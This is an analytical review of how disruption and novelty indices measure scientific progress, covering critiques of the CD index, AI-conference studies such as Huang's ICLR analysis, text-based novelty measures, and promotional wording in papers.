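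*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) shows how much a single much-cited reference can change a paper's score. A hypothetical paper scores 0.69 if others cite that reference at a rate typical of the 1980s, and 0.45 at a rate typical of the 2000s. An earlier version, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024), includes a real example. Other researchers had contrasted the high score of Watson and Crick's paper with the −0.017 of the 2001 human genome paper. Watson and Crick cited 6 works, while the genome paper cited 452.

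Petersen and colleagues tested the idea in several ways. They simulated citation networks and found that the distribution of scores stays stable when reference lists don't grow. Among 3 million real papers from 1990 to 2009, those with 50 references scored about 0.06 lower than those with 5, other things being equal, a difference larger than the average paper's score. They also report support from a comparison of ordinary articles in *PNAS* with the journal's longer online-only articles, which differ mainly in having more references.

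They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for these biases. Scores rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, and the total change over the two decades was about 0.00045, which they call noise. The original team object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline, and that the sample excludes papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, where disruptive work may be concentrated. These are fair points about the history of science since 1945, but the recent period matters more for a forecast, and it may show little decline.

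Citation inflation can shrink a positive score by raising n_k, but a larger n_k can't make the score negative. Yet one analysis of 41 million papers found that the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. More people must have started citing papers together with their references, which supports the original team's case.

Longer reference lists could also reduce the share of positive scores. A later paper with 50 references is more likely than one with 10 to include something from the focal paper's list, even by chance, as Park, Leahey and Funk acknowledged in 2023. Authors who cite their own earlier papers alongside their latest one have the same effect. The falling share of positive scores could therefore still have a mechanical cause, though the arithmetic of n_k alone can't explain it. Nobody has yet shown convincingly how much of the decline would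 remain if authors had kept citing at the 1960s rate.

### A hundred and five studies

The original team's broadest defence is that many other researchers have also found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, lists 105 studies with information on trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. To compile the list, the five started with the 1,587 works that cite any of four well-known papers on disruption, added others by hand, and included studies whether or not they found a decline.

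The number 105 overstates the amount of independent evidence. The list includes the 2023 article, the 2025 reply, and the critique by Holst and colleagues, the last on the grounds that its regressions still show a significant decline. Some entries report no trend in disruption. One found that research teams have fewer new collaborators than they used to, and that teams with fewer new collaborators produce less disruptive papers. Wu and colleagues describe this as consistent with a decline.

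Many of the studies also share data and a formula. Twenty use Microsoft Academic Graph, and another seven use SciSciNet, which derives from it. If growing reference lists bias the CD index, they'll bias it in all of these studies, so repeating the calculation won't reveal the problem. Switching to a variant of the index may not help much either, because the variants use the same counts.

The studies that don't use citations are more interesting. One found that a rival was less than half as likely to displace the leading firm in a US industry by the 2010s as in the late 1990s. Another used the wording of US patents to measure their disruptive potential, and found that the average had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others scored car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints by how closely they resembled earlier and later ones.

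Missing references can't explain these results, but the studies of products may have a similar problem. The first phones in a dataset are likely to look original because it contains no earlier phones for them to resemble. Something similar may affect the US court cases, which show one of the largest declines on the list. Their average score fell from 0.807 in 1800 to 0.003 in 2000, but a judge in 1800 had few American precedents to cite. Even a sound result about firms or prints is only weak evidence about scientific ideas.

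The inventory also includes exceptions. Disruption rose in fetal surgery and, in some studies, in AI. Wu and colleagues argue that a mechanical artefact wouldn't produce such varied results. This counts against the claim that the results are entirely an artefact, but the artefact could still be large, since a real increase in a young field could outweigh a general downward bias. The results of one patent reanalysis are also mixed. After restoring the missing references to patents from before 1976, Macher and colleagues still found a decline, but it was smaller and was followed by a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008.

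### Growing fields and entrenched papers

A decline in average disruptiveness could be real even if there is no shortage of ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, a 2021 study of 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans proposed one explanation. When a field publishes more than anyone can read, researchers rely on works they already know. Those works collect still more citations, while new papers compete for the remaining attention, so a good idea can be published and fail to spread. According to Wu and colleagues, the share of disruptive papers in Chu and Evans's data dropped from about 49% to 13% as fields grew. A veteran immunologist responding to the study in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* recognized the pattern and described such a field as "ossified".

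The explanation is plausible, but citation inflation would produce similar numbers. In a large field, the references in any new paper tend to be more heavily cited, which raises n_k and lowers the score whether or not researchers have stopped paying attention to new ideas. Countries with more publications also tend to have lower scores. In data that Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed, the ten countries with the highest share of positive scores averaged 1,836 publications, and the ten with the lowest averaged 27,196.

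The choice between these explanations matters for forecasting. If Chu and Evans are right, a rapidly growing field may be wasting ideas it has already produced, and better ways of finding them could speed it up. There is no such backlog if the pattern is arithmetic.

### The average and the number

The average has probably still declined after allowing for both objections, but by far less than 90%. Even a real decline of 90% wouldn't mean that breakthroughs had become rarer in absolute terms. In the invented example below, every highly disruptive paper scores 0.80 and every other paper scores 0.

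| Year | Papers published | Highly disruptive papers | Share of papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 0.016 |
| 1990 | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 2010 | 160,000 | 200 | 0.125% | 0.001 |

The average falls by 94% even though the field produces 200 breakthroughs every year. If the number of breakthroughs had doubled to 400 by 2010, the average would still have fallen by 88%. The third column shows how fast new ideas arrive, while the average reflects how much research each breakthrough takes. If each paper takes about as much work as before, a breakthrough in 2010 takes sixteen times as much research as one in 1970, which would fit economists' separate evidence of falling research productivity.

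Real counts of highly disruptive papers are uncertain. The study of 41 million papers that found fewer positive scores also found a stable number of highly disruptive papers from 1965 to 2020, but it relied on the same kind of index. Citation inflation lowers later papers' scores, so a steady count above a fixed threshold could hide a real increase. It could also hide a decrease, because a paper with three citations can score above 0.25 and a larger literature contains more such papers. The evidence is compatible with a roughly constant number of breakthroughs each year, but it can't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

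## What disruption indices show for AI research

Wu and colleagues cite exceptions, including AI, as evidence that the general decline in disruptiveness is real. But their inventory also includes several AI studies that found a decline.

Few of the studies that calculated these scores were meant to measure the pace of AI research. *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) examined whether authors from different kinds of institution do more disruptive work together. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared universities with companies. *Disruption in Marketing academia* (van Zutphen, 2023), a master's thesis, used AI journals only as a benchmark. *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* (Lau and Lau), a final-year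 student project at the University of Hong Kong, scored recent conference papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), the largest study of a single AI conference, examined whether peer reviewers recognize papers that later change the field.

The inventory also includes a 2026 study of AI patents by Likun Cao and Xintong Cai and a 2024 study by Kun Tang and colleagues that measures disruption from the content of papers instead of their citations.

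| Study | Works scored | Years | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Li and Yi | 646,100 AI papers in Microsoft Academic Graph | 1950–2019 | Average percentile of disruptiveness | Down to 2014, then reportedly up |
| Liang and colleagues | AI conference papers | 1995–2020 | Disruption index | Sharply up after 2010 |
| Van Zutphen | 10,148 papers from four AI journals in Web of Science, before filtering | 1975–2019 | DI5 without n_k | Down in the last years, though this varies with the citation window |
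| Kun Tang and colleagues | 665,000 papers by AI researchers in Scopus | 1961–2023 | Text-based score | Down |
| Cao and Cai | US AI patents | 1976–2020 | Disruption score | Down over the last two decades |
| Lau and Lau | 16,202 papers from four conferences in OpenAlex | 2020–2024 | DI5 without n_k | Dip in 2021, then up |
| Huang | 36,113 submissions to one conference, matched to Semantic Scholar | 2017–2025 | EDM | Roughly flat |

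The rise in the first row may be a misreading. In their abstract, Tang, Li and Yi use the phrase "startling upward trends" to describe the diversity of authors' affiliations. Wu and colleagues quote the phrase as a description of disruptiveness after 2014, adding the subject in brackets. Disruptiveness may well have risen too, since Liang and colleagues found an increase in a different set of papers. But the first-row result is the main one behind the claim that AI is an exception, and it shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

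### Databases, citation windows and normalization

The studies disagree partly because they cover different literatures. Van Zutphen scored only journals, but AI researchers usually publish at conferences. Journal articles in AI often extend an earlier conference paper, and citing both versions makes the journal article look consolidating. Lau and Lau used conferences, but 59% of their papers come from CVPR, which specializes in computer vision. They kept 1,895 papers from ICLR, which accepted 6,474 in those years by Huang's count. If the missing papers differ from the others, or if the mix of conferences changed from year to year, the average score could shift without any change in the research.

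Databases also differ in how many references they record. Park and colleagues found that 23.1% of works in SciSciNet scored 1, against 4.3% in the Web of Science. SciSciNet derives from Microsoft Academic Graph, which is also the source for the 646,100 AI papers, so missing references in early records could explain part of the long decline before 2014. The Web of Science is missing references too. In van Zutphen's regressions on marketing papers, each missing reference was associated with a score 0.02 to 0.03 higher, so an old paper with ten missing references would score 0.2 to 0.3 higher on a scale from −1 to 1.

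The two student projects used an unusually generous version of the index. It combines DI5's threshold of five cited references with the removal of n_k, so it excludes later papers that cite between one and four of the focal paper's references. The paper in the earlier example had 60 citations from papers that cite none of its references and 20 from papers that cite at least one, including 5 that cite at least five. It scored 0.20 on the original index but scores (60 − 5)/(60 + 5), or 0.85, on this one.

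This version is also sensitive to incomplete records. A later paper that cites six of the original paper's references no longer counts as dependent if the database has linked only four. New conference papers are likely to have more of these gaps than older ones, which could produce a rise like the one in the Hong Kong data. Lau and Lau also point to a small group of papers with few citations and very high scores, which they think may shape the field before they are widely recognized. That is possible, but a paper can get a perfect score from a single citation if the citing paper cites none of its references.

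Disruption scores depend heavily on the length of the citation window. The AI papers in Van Zutphen's thesis averaged 0.35 over three years, 0.46 over five and 0.63 over ten. The sets of papers differ somewhat, because each paper needed at least ten citations within the window to qualify, but the gap is bigger than most of the trends in dispute. The thesis calls the AI trend in the final years "somewhat inconclusive" because different windows give different results. The Hong Kong project compares papers from 2020, which had about five years to collect citations, with papers from 2024, which had one or two. If scores rise with age, the shorter window would lower the newest scores, so it can't explain the increase after 2021.

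Fast turnover probably raises disruption scores across AI. Researchers in a fast-moving field soon stop citing old papers, whether or not any particular new paper replaced them. A focal paper still cited after three years can then look disruptive just because its references have aged. This might partly explain why AI scored well above marketing in all four of van Zutphen's samples, by 0.40 with the three-year window. It might also raise scores after 2010, when the field began publishing much faster, even if the share of papers with new ideas hadn't changed.

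Normalization can reverse a trend. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023) took the data behind the well-known general decline and weighted the scores to account for growth in publications. The weighted scores for papers were nearly flat over fifty years, with a modest rise since 2000. In another study in the inventory, physics papers show a decline on the original index and no trend on a rescaled one, but the rescaling is designed to remove differences between years. The scores for the 646,100 AI papers are percentiles, which record rank, so an AI paper's percentile can rise while its raw score falls if the scores of the papers it is ranked against fall faster.

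The patent results may be consistent with the others. Cao and Cai found declining disruption in nearly all subcategories of AI patents, but average disruption can fall even as the number of highly disruptive patents grows. Highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.

These studies differ too much in data and method to establish whether AI research has become more or less disruptive since the deep learning boom began. Disruption scores tend to rise for conference papers and fall for journal papers and patents. This could be because new ideas now appear first at conferences, but the choice of index could also produce the same pattern.

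### Thirty-six thousand conference submissions

Huang's study deserves more attention because it includes rejected papers. It covers nine years of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, which publishes reviewers' scores for every submission. Over those years, submissions grew from 489 to 11,663.

Huang built a citation network from these submissions alone, so a reference counts only if both papers are ICLR submissions. The Transformer paper is absent because it appeared at a different conference. In this sparse network, the CD index covers only 35% of the papers, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose one later submission cites a paper and none of its references. If the paper has no references within the network, it scores 1. If it has one reference that 200 other submissions cite, it scores 1/201,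 or about 0.005. Lin and colleagues interpret the index as a comparison between a paper and its most-cited reference, but in this network that reference is often missing.

Recent papers are the most likely to lack a CD score. Only one of the eight papers that won ICLR's top awards in 2024 and 2025 has one, while all eight have an EDM score. The EDM, which compares a paper's place among its ancestors with its place among its descendants, covers 62% of submissions. But only 12,831 submissions have any citation from another ICLR paper, so at least 9,471 of the 22,302 papers with an EDM score have none, and their scores can't reflect how later ICLR researchers used them. The EDM's inventors excluded such papers.

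The average EDM was 0.823 for 2017 and 0.747 for 2024, a trend Huang describes as essentially flat. The difference is small but not negligible, at more than half the typical spread of scores within a year. It may also reflect where the data begin and end. Papers from 2017 have no earlier submissions in the network to depend on, and papers from 2024 and 2025 have had little time for later papers to build on them.

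Even a flat average score would be hard to interpret as a rate of progress. If the distribution of scores stayed the same while ICLR submissions grew 24-fold from 2017 to 2025, the number of papers above any given score would also have grown about 24-fold. The number of conceptual advances is unlikely to have grown that much. The score more likely reflects a paper's position relative to others in the citation network.

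Huang also sorted papers by how they might have changed the field. Papers were labeled "topic initiators" if their topic at least doubled its share of submissions afterwards. Topics grew 7.55 times as much after these papers as after others from the same years, but a large difference was guaranteed because growth was the condition for getting the label. The test also depends only on a paper's topic and year, so every submission on a fast-growing topic can qualify, however derivative. In all, 22% of submissions earned at least one label of this kind, which is far too many for a count of conceptual advances.

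### Predicting citations

Huang's main result is that the EDM identifies highly cited papers much better than competing measures do. Huang measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a highly cited paper scores higher than a paper that isn't highly cited. Suppose two highly cited papers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three others score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The first highly cited paper outscores all three others and the second outscores two, so the highly cited paper scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

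That is the EDM's result on the real data. The CD index reached 0.60. A similar method that ignores the direction of citations reached 0.49, no better than chance, which suggests that the benefit comes from separating a paper's past from its future. A language model that rated each paper from its title and abstract reached 0.42, so it tended to rate the highly cited papers slightly lower.

A high EDM score is not a reliable sign that a paper is highly cited, even with an AUC of 0.83. Only 739 submissions, about 2%, counted as highly cited. The top tenth of papers by EDM contains about 2,230, so at least two-thirds of those were not highly cited.

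Citations are a poor proxy for new ideas, because people also cite datasets, convenient tools and the baselines they have to beat. A measure could predict citations perfectly without distinguishing a new idea from a useful dataset. And if the goal were to find highly cited papers, nobody would need the EDM, because they could just count citations.

The test is also partly circular, because Huang counted citations within the same ICLR network that produced the EDM scores, and the training procedure gives extra weight to well-cited papers. The comparison includes thousands of uncited papers, so some of the EDM's success may come from distinguishing cited papers from uncited ones.

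Huang ran a second test that measured disruption directly, and the results were almost the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, labelled each of 50 papers as disruptive or not. The language-model rater scored 0.75 against those labels, the CD index 0.57 and the EDM 0.50, which is chance. This test is also weak, because only nine papers counted as disruptive and two runs of Claude agreed on just two of them. No human expert checked the labels, so the 0.75 mostly shows that two language models rate disruption similarly.

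The rater was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models might do better. It was instructed not to count an improved benchmark or a careful empirical study as disruptive. If many highly cited ICLR papers are of that kind, its 0.42 could partly reflect those instructions. It also gave 7 out of 10 to most of the 27 award-winning papers from 2021 to 2025 and never gave more than 8, so it couldn't distinguish the best papers from the merely promising ones.

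### Important papers with low scores

The EDM also misses some of the contributions that won awards. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs* (2021) described image generation as reversing a continuous process that gradually turns a picture into noise. It gave researchers a common mathematical framework for diffusion models, which had previously come in separate versions. The EDM puts it at the 26th percentile and another award winner, on how diffusion models generalize, at the 2nd.

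Huang explains that these papers extended existing lines of research, so the later work that built on them stayed close to the earlier work they drew on. Kohn and Sham's paper had the same problem with the CD index.

Rankings of individual papers are also unstable. When Huang repeated the calculation with different random starting points, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.55, and a paper in the top tenth of one run had well under an even chance of being in the top tenth of another. Changing how the program generated and ordered its walks through the network produced rankings that had a slightly negative correlation with the main ones. Across all these runs, the AUC for highly cited papers ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, with the headline figure at the top of that range. Huang still considers the overall patterns reliable, but a list of the field's most disruptive papers from any one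 run would be nearly worthless.

This instability matters for the study's most striking claim, that reviewers' scores are almost unrelated to later disruptiveness. The correlation between a paper's average review score and its EDM was −0.003. Accepted papers had an average EDM of 0.760, and rejected papers had an average of 0.762.

Reviewers may be poor at spotting papers that will redirect research, but a noisy disruption score would correlate weakly with review scores even if reviewers judged well. The correlation also covers only accepted papers, which all met a similar standard, so their review scores fall in a narrower range. The comparison with rejected papers avoids that problem, but 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared on a preprint server or in any other index, and those that did were probably better than the average rejected submission.

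Huang adds that reviewers favour fashionable topics, since papers on text-to-video generation and diffusion get higher review scores than their EDM would suggest, and papers on quantum machine learning get lower ones. But the reviewers may be right about diffusion, because the EDM gives low scores to some of the most important papers on that topic.

### Universities and companies

Liang and colleagues found that AI papers written entirely by company researchers scored 42% higher on disruption, on average, than papers written entirely by academics. Industry teams were also more likely to produce highly cited papers. In 2022, industry teams proposed 25 leading models in language and vision, while academic teams proposed two.

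Academic papers scored higher on atypicality, a measure of novelty based on how unusual a paper's combinations of references are. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for industry. Liang and colleagues suggest that industry papers score high on disruption because companies often introduce new neural network designs that make older ones obsolete.

The data are consistent with companies producing the ideas that matter, but also with universities producing more new ideas and companies making the successful ones work at scale. The 42% is a raw difference between averages, and disruption scores usually average close to zero, so the absolute gap may be small. Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, seniority and field when they modelled citations and novelty, but they report no such model for disruption.

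A 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues suggests the opposite. They followed 143,000 AI researchers across 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, researchers who moved from universities to companies became less disruptive afterwards, and their papers were less novel and less cited the longer they stayed.

Both findings can be true. Companies may hire people who already write disruptive papers, which would keep industry's average higher even though each person's score falls after the move. The conference papers that Liang and colleagues studied are also a narrower and more prestigious sample. And researchers who join a company may keep having good ideas that their employer doesn't let them publish.

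Collaboration across institutions doesn't seem to make papers much more disruptive. Tang, Li and Yi found that papers with diverse affiliations were 1.75% less disruptive than comparable papers whose authors came from similar institutions, a difference too small to matter for a forecast.

Some evidence suggests that disruption scores in AI track practical importance. *Research on the Relationship between the Disruptiveness of Scientific Papers and Their Technological Impact* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) linked more than 680,000 AI papers to patents. Patents were more likely to cite the more disruptive papers, and cited them sooner. But the study didn't separate the reasons for citing a paper, and an inventor may cite one as background without using its idea.

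### Preprints, uncited tools and secret methods

AI researchers usually post a preprint before a conference accepts the paper, and a database may list the two versions as separate works. This splits the citations and can greatly change a disruption score. In the earlier example, 60 papers cited only the focal paper, 20 cited it with its references, and 120 cited only the references, for a score of 0.20. Now suppose half of the papers that cite those references cite preprint versions that the database hasn't merged with the published ones. Ten of the 20 papers then appear to cite only the focal paper, and n_k falls from 120 to 60. The score becomes (70 − 10)/(70 + 10 + 60), or 0.43, more than double the original.

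Preprints also change how discoveries appear in the citation record. Huang looked for teams that had made the same breakthrough independently and found 162 candidate pairs, but only four were on the same topic. One explanation is that a second team can read the first team's preprint and cite it before submitting its own paper. That citation would lower the second paper's CD score, as a similar citation did for Higgs's. But a network limited to one conference will also miss pairs whose papers appeared in different places.

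Successful ideas eventually stop attracting citations. Almost everyone who trains a neural network uses backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter should change, but few of them cite the 1986 paper that made it popular. Any citation measure therefore misses some of the most important ideas. The missing citations can also inflate the disruption scores of later papers, because a paper that depends heavily on backpropagation looks independent of earlier work if neither it nor its readers cite the source.

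Even public submissions are hard to track. Huang matched 98.8% of the 2017 submissions to a Semantic Scholar record, but only 70.9% of those from 2025. The unmatched papers are mostly recent ones and rejected ones whose authors never posted a preprint. A gap that widens over time is worse for a forecaster than a constant one, because it can create or hide a trend.

Secrecy at the leading laboratories is the largest gap in this evidence, and nobody can measure it from publications. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, size, training data and training method. The comparison by Liang and colleagues ends in 2020, before much of the move toward secrecy, so its high scores for industry come from a period when companies published more of their best work.

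Even when an idea becomes public, a citation index may give it the wrong date and author. OpenAI released its first large reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing a detailed account of how it trained the model with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in a January 2025 paper, which researchers who build on the technique can cite. An index would therefore record the advance a few months late and credit it to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had also kept its method secret, the index might have recorded nothing, even though the idea was already making models much more capable.

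## Measuring novelty and hype from the wording of papers

Citation scores take years to settle, but the text of a paper is available on the day it comes out. With a measure based on wording, a forecaster could in principle assess published ideas in the year they appear.

### Distances and unusual combinations

*A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) groups novelty measures by whether they use citation links, text, or several kinds of data. Many text measures start with an embedding model, which turns a document into a list of several hundred numbers. Documents on similar subjects get similar lists, so the cosine distance between two lists (the same calculation as in the EDM) roughly measures how different the documents are.

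The simplest novelty score is a paper's distance from earlier work. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) bases this score on how far an article's title and abstract are from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years.

These distances shrink as a literature grows, even if the ideas are just as new. If papers were points scattered at random on a map, quadrupling their number would halve the typical distance between a point and its nearest neighbor. The information systems study avoids this problem by rescaling the scores within each year. The rescaled scores can be used to identify unusual papers within a year, but not to compare novelty between years, which is necessary for measuring a rate. At ICLR, where submissions grew 24-fold, uncorrected distances would probably have fallen regardless of how new the ideas were.

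Other measures look for unusual combinations of sources. *SC4ANM* (2025) describes a method from 2021 that embeds the title of every work a paper cites and calculates the distance between each pair. A paper with 40 references has 780 pairs, and its score is the distance at a chosen percentile. An older method, by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, ignores the text and counts how often two journals appear in the same reference list:

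z = (observed count − count expected by chance) / standard deviation

If two journals appear together 5 times, and chance would give 20 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is −3. A paper whose most unusual pairs have very low z-scores gets a high novelty score. The Transformer paper would probably get a low novelty score, because it drew mostly on other work on neural networks and translation.

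### Removing a concept from the literature

Those scores describe a paper when it appears. In *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a concept later rearranged a field. For each of five historical cases, they chose a target concept and nine others from the surrounding field.

They embedded the field's papers and several short descriptions of each concept, then assigned each paper to the concept it most resembled, dropping any that didn't clearly match one. A concept's centre in a given year was the average vector of its papers from that year and the years around it. They then deleted the target's papers and checked how much the arrangement of the centres changed. They measured the arrangement by the sum of squared distances from the centres to their average and, separately, by the average cosine distance between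 pairs of centres.

A concept that reorganized its field should matter more to this arrangement after some turning point than before it:

D = (average change after − average change before) / typical year-to-year variation

If deleting the concept changes the spread by 0.02 in an average year before the turning point and 0.05 afterwards, and the yearly figures typically vary by 0.01, then D is 3. Ntounis and colleagues calculated D for every possible turning point and kept the year that gave the target its largest score. With that year as the turning point, they ranked all ten concepts by the absolute value of D, using whichever of the two measures gave the larger value.

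| Target concept | Turning point | Rank | Size of D | Papers assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | 1902 | 1 | 7.61 | 16 of 2,314 |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 1937 | 1 | 2.50 | 34 of 599 |
| Higgs mechanism | 1959 | 1 | 14.57 | 108 of 27,591 |
| Deep learning | 2011 | 1 | 3.13 | 1,044 of 16,152 |
| Attention | 2012 | 4 | 1.64 | 63 of 37,598 |

The largest score in the table, for the Higgs mechanism, is an error. The only paper assigned to the mechanism before its turning point was an unrelated 1956 article on cosmic time. A single paper gave almost no yearly variation, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Without that article, D falls to 1.24 and the Higgs mechanism drops to eighth place. Ntounis and colleagues found the error and don't count the case as evidence.

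Deep learning's first place is also uncertain. Graphical models and convex optimization, two older approaches, were close behind, at 2.89 each. The ranking also favours the target, because it compares all the concepts in the target's best year. Across all years, a different concept had the highest score in the deep learning case. When Ntounis and colleagues shuffled the concept labels at random, about 9% of the shuffles produced a maximum at least as large as the real one.

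They explain attention's fourth place by saying that it emerged in a field that was already changing rapidly. That may be part of the reason, but the 2012 turning point is a bigger problem. It comes two years before researchers introduced attention to neural translation and five years before the Transformer paper, so the method probably wasn't detecting the Transformer. For attention, 97% of the random shuffles matched or exceeded the real maximum.

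Only 63 papers were assigned to attention, which is also suspiciously low for a collection that runs to 2023, when Transformers were widely used. A paper that uses a Transformer to translate text or label images may be classified under translation or vision. Deleting the 63 papers would then leave most of the idea's influence in place. Citation measures miss backpropagation for a similar reason.

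The ranks also depend on the embedding model. Ntounis and colleagues tried five, and both deep learning and attention ranked anywhere from first to fifth. With one model, attention ranked first and deep learning fourth. So we can learn little about attention from its low rank in the main analysis, and deep learning's high rank there only weakly supports the method.

Even a reliable version of this method wouldn't count new ideas, because someone has to name the candidate concepts in advance. The method also measures adoption rather than invention. For example, the program didn't assign Einstein's 1905 paper to special relativity, even though the paper is in the special relativity collection. Adoption is still worth measuring, since an idea that nobody takes up isn't a conceptual advance.

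### Training a model to recognize novelty

Yan, Li and Feng (2025), in *NoveltyRank*, trained language models to judge the novelty of AI papers directly. Training requires thousands of papers whose novelty is already known. No such collection exists, so they used conference acceptance as a substitute, labelling 9,852 papers accepted at leading conferences as novel and 50,442 randomly chosen preprints as not novel. The models received each paper's title and abstract, along with information about similar earlier papers. The test papers appeared after mid-March 2025.

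In the first test, the models classified one paper at a time, and 12.5% of the 10,889 papers had the "novel" label. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no special training for the task, classified almost every paper as novel. Only 12.0% of the papers it picked had the label, which is no better than picking at random. The smaller OpenAI model that rated ICLR papers in Huang's study was also poor at telling them apart. The best of the trained models found 73.5% of the papers labelled novel, but only about one in five of its picks was correct. Another model, SciBERT, had the highest accuracy at 74.4%, which is still below the 87.5% that would come from classifying every paper as not novel.

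The models did better when they compared two papers from the same area, only one of which had been accepted. SciBERT chose the accepted paper 75.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 chose it 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These labels probably capture conceptual novelty only weakly. Conferences also reward thorough experiments and clear writing, so a model could do well by recognizing a polished abstract. A random preprint might contain a new idea, or might be waiting for a decision from the same conferences. The decisions are also noisy. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated the 2025 conference from its reviewers' first ratings and estimated that a second set of reviewers would have accepted only about 54% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% by chance.

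Asking reviewers about novelty directly may not help much. ICLR did this in 2022 and 2023, and *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares the answers with the conference's decisions. It uses the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. Technical novelty ratings matched the decision (high with acceptance, low with rejection) for 93.5% of papers, and empirical novelty ratings did for 97.0%. This is limited support for the NoveltyRank labels, because the comparison leaves out the large middle group and reviewers may give high novelty scores to papers they like.

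Acceptance labels would also be a poor measure of the rate of progress, because the number of papers counted as "novel" would grow with the size of the conferences.

### Counting promotional words

Researchers who study hype in scientific writing often count words from a list of 139 that Neil Millar and colleagues compiled from US medical grant applications. The list includes "groundbreaking", "revolutionary" and "unprecedented".

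*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) analysed 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Promotional words in abstracts rose about 50%, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Words claiming novelty more than doubled, and words about scale tripled. Promotional language overall rose more slowly in preprints from other fields. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) counted the same kind of words in 17 million journal articles and found that they are now more common in computer science than in any other field.

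However, the list wasn't designed for machine learning. It also contains "robust", "scalable", "efficient" and "generalizable", which often describe properties that researchers have tested. A paper on making image classifiers robust to small changes in the input would look promotional just for naming its subject. Words about scale may have become more common partly because models became much larger.

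The best evidence on what promotional words predict comes from grant applications. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, and about 3,200 to two US agencies. In the Danish data, one extra promotional word per 100 words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other factors. It was also associated with an increase in novelty equal to 17.5% of the median score, where novelty was measured by unusual combinations of cited journals. Funded applications with more promotional words led to papers in journals with higher average citation rates.

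In these data, promotional language is a sign of more novelty. But the novelty score had no significant link with funding, which suggests that the wording may have mattered more to funders than the unusual combinations did. Peng and colleagues measured impact by the journals' citation rates rather than the papers' own citations. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* also links promotional language to funding, in more than 11,000 biomedical applications, but does not determine the cause.

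For published papers, the link between promotional language and reviewers' comments depends on how novel the work is. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared the introductions of 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with their reviews. More promotional introductions were associated with more favourable comments on novelty when the paper's combination of cited journals was very unusual, and with more disagreement among reviewers when it was moderately unusual. Every paper in the sample had been accepted, so the study can't show whether promotion helps weak papers get published.

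Nobody appears to have run a similar test on machine learning papers. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared citations with how easy an abstract is to read, but didn't check whether promotional words predict novelty or later impact. Counting such words measures only a paper's tone, not whether its results hold up.

### What AI-assisted writing does to the scores

Language models have changed scientific vocabulary quickly enough to affect all these counts. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of one large publisher's abstracts containing "robust" rose from 1.7% in 2021 to 5.1% in 2025, and the share containing "innovative" rose from 1.5% to 3.2%. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the frequency of 20 words that AI systems use unusually often rose by about 130% between 2015 and 2025, in both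 abstracts and main text.

Cunningham and colleagues found about 30% more promotional words in articles with the strongest signs of AI writing than in those with the weakest. Part of that gap arises because "groundbreaking" is on both the list of promotional words and the list of words typical of AI writing. Still, the recent rise in promotional language may be due more to AI writing tools than to researchers making bolder claims.

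AI-assisted writing may also affect citation scores. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) estimated how much of the text in about two million articles resembled language model output. They compared papers by the same author in the same field, using a version of the CD index without n_k. In 2021, more AI-like text was associated with lower disruption scores (a coefficient of −0.165 for citations over 18 months). The coefficient was close to zero in 2022, then rose to 0.274 in 2023 and 0.335 in 2024. At the 2024 value, ten percentage points more AI-like text corresponds to a score about 0.03 higher.

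The articles are mostly biomedical. A separate estimate for computer science was also positive (0.485), but it didn't compare authors with their own earlier work.

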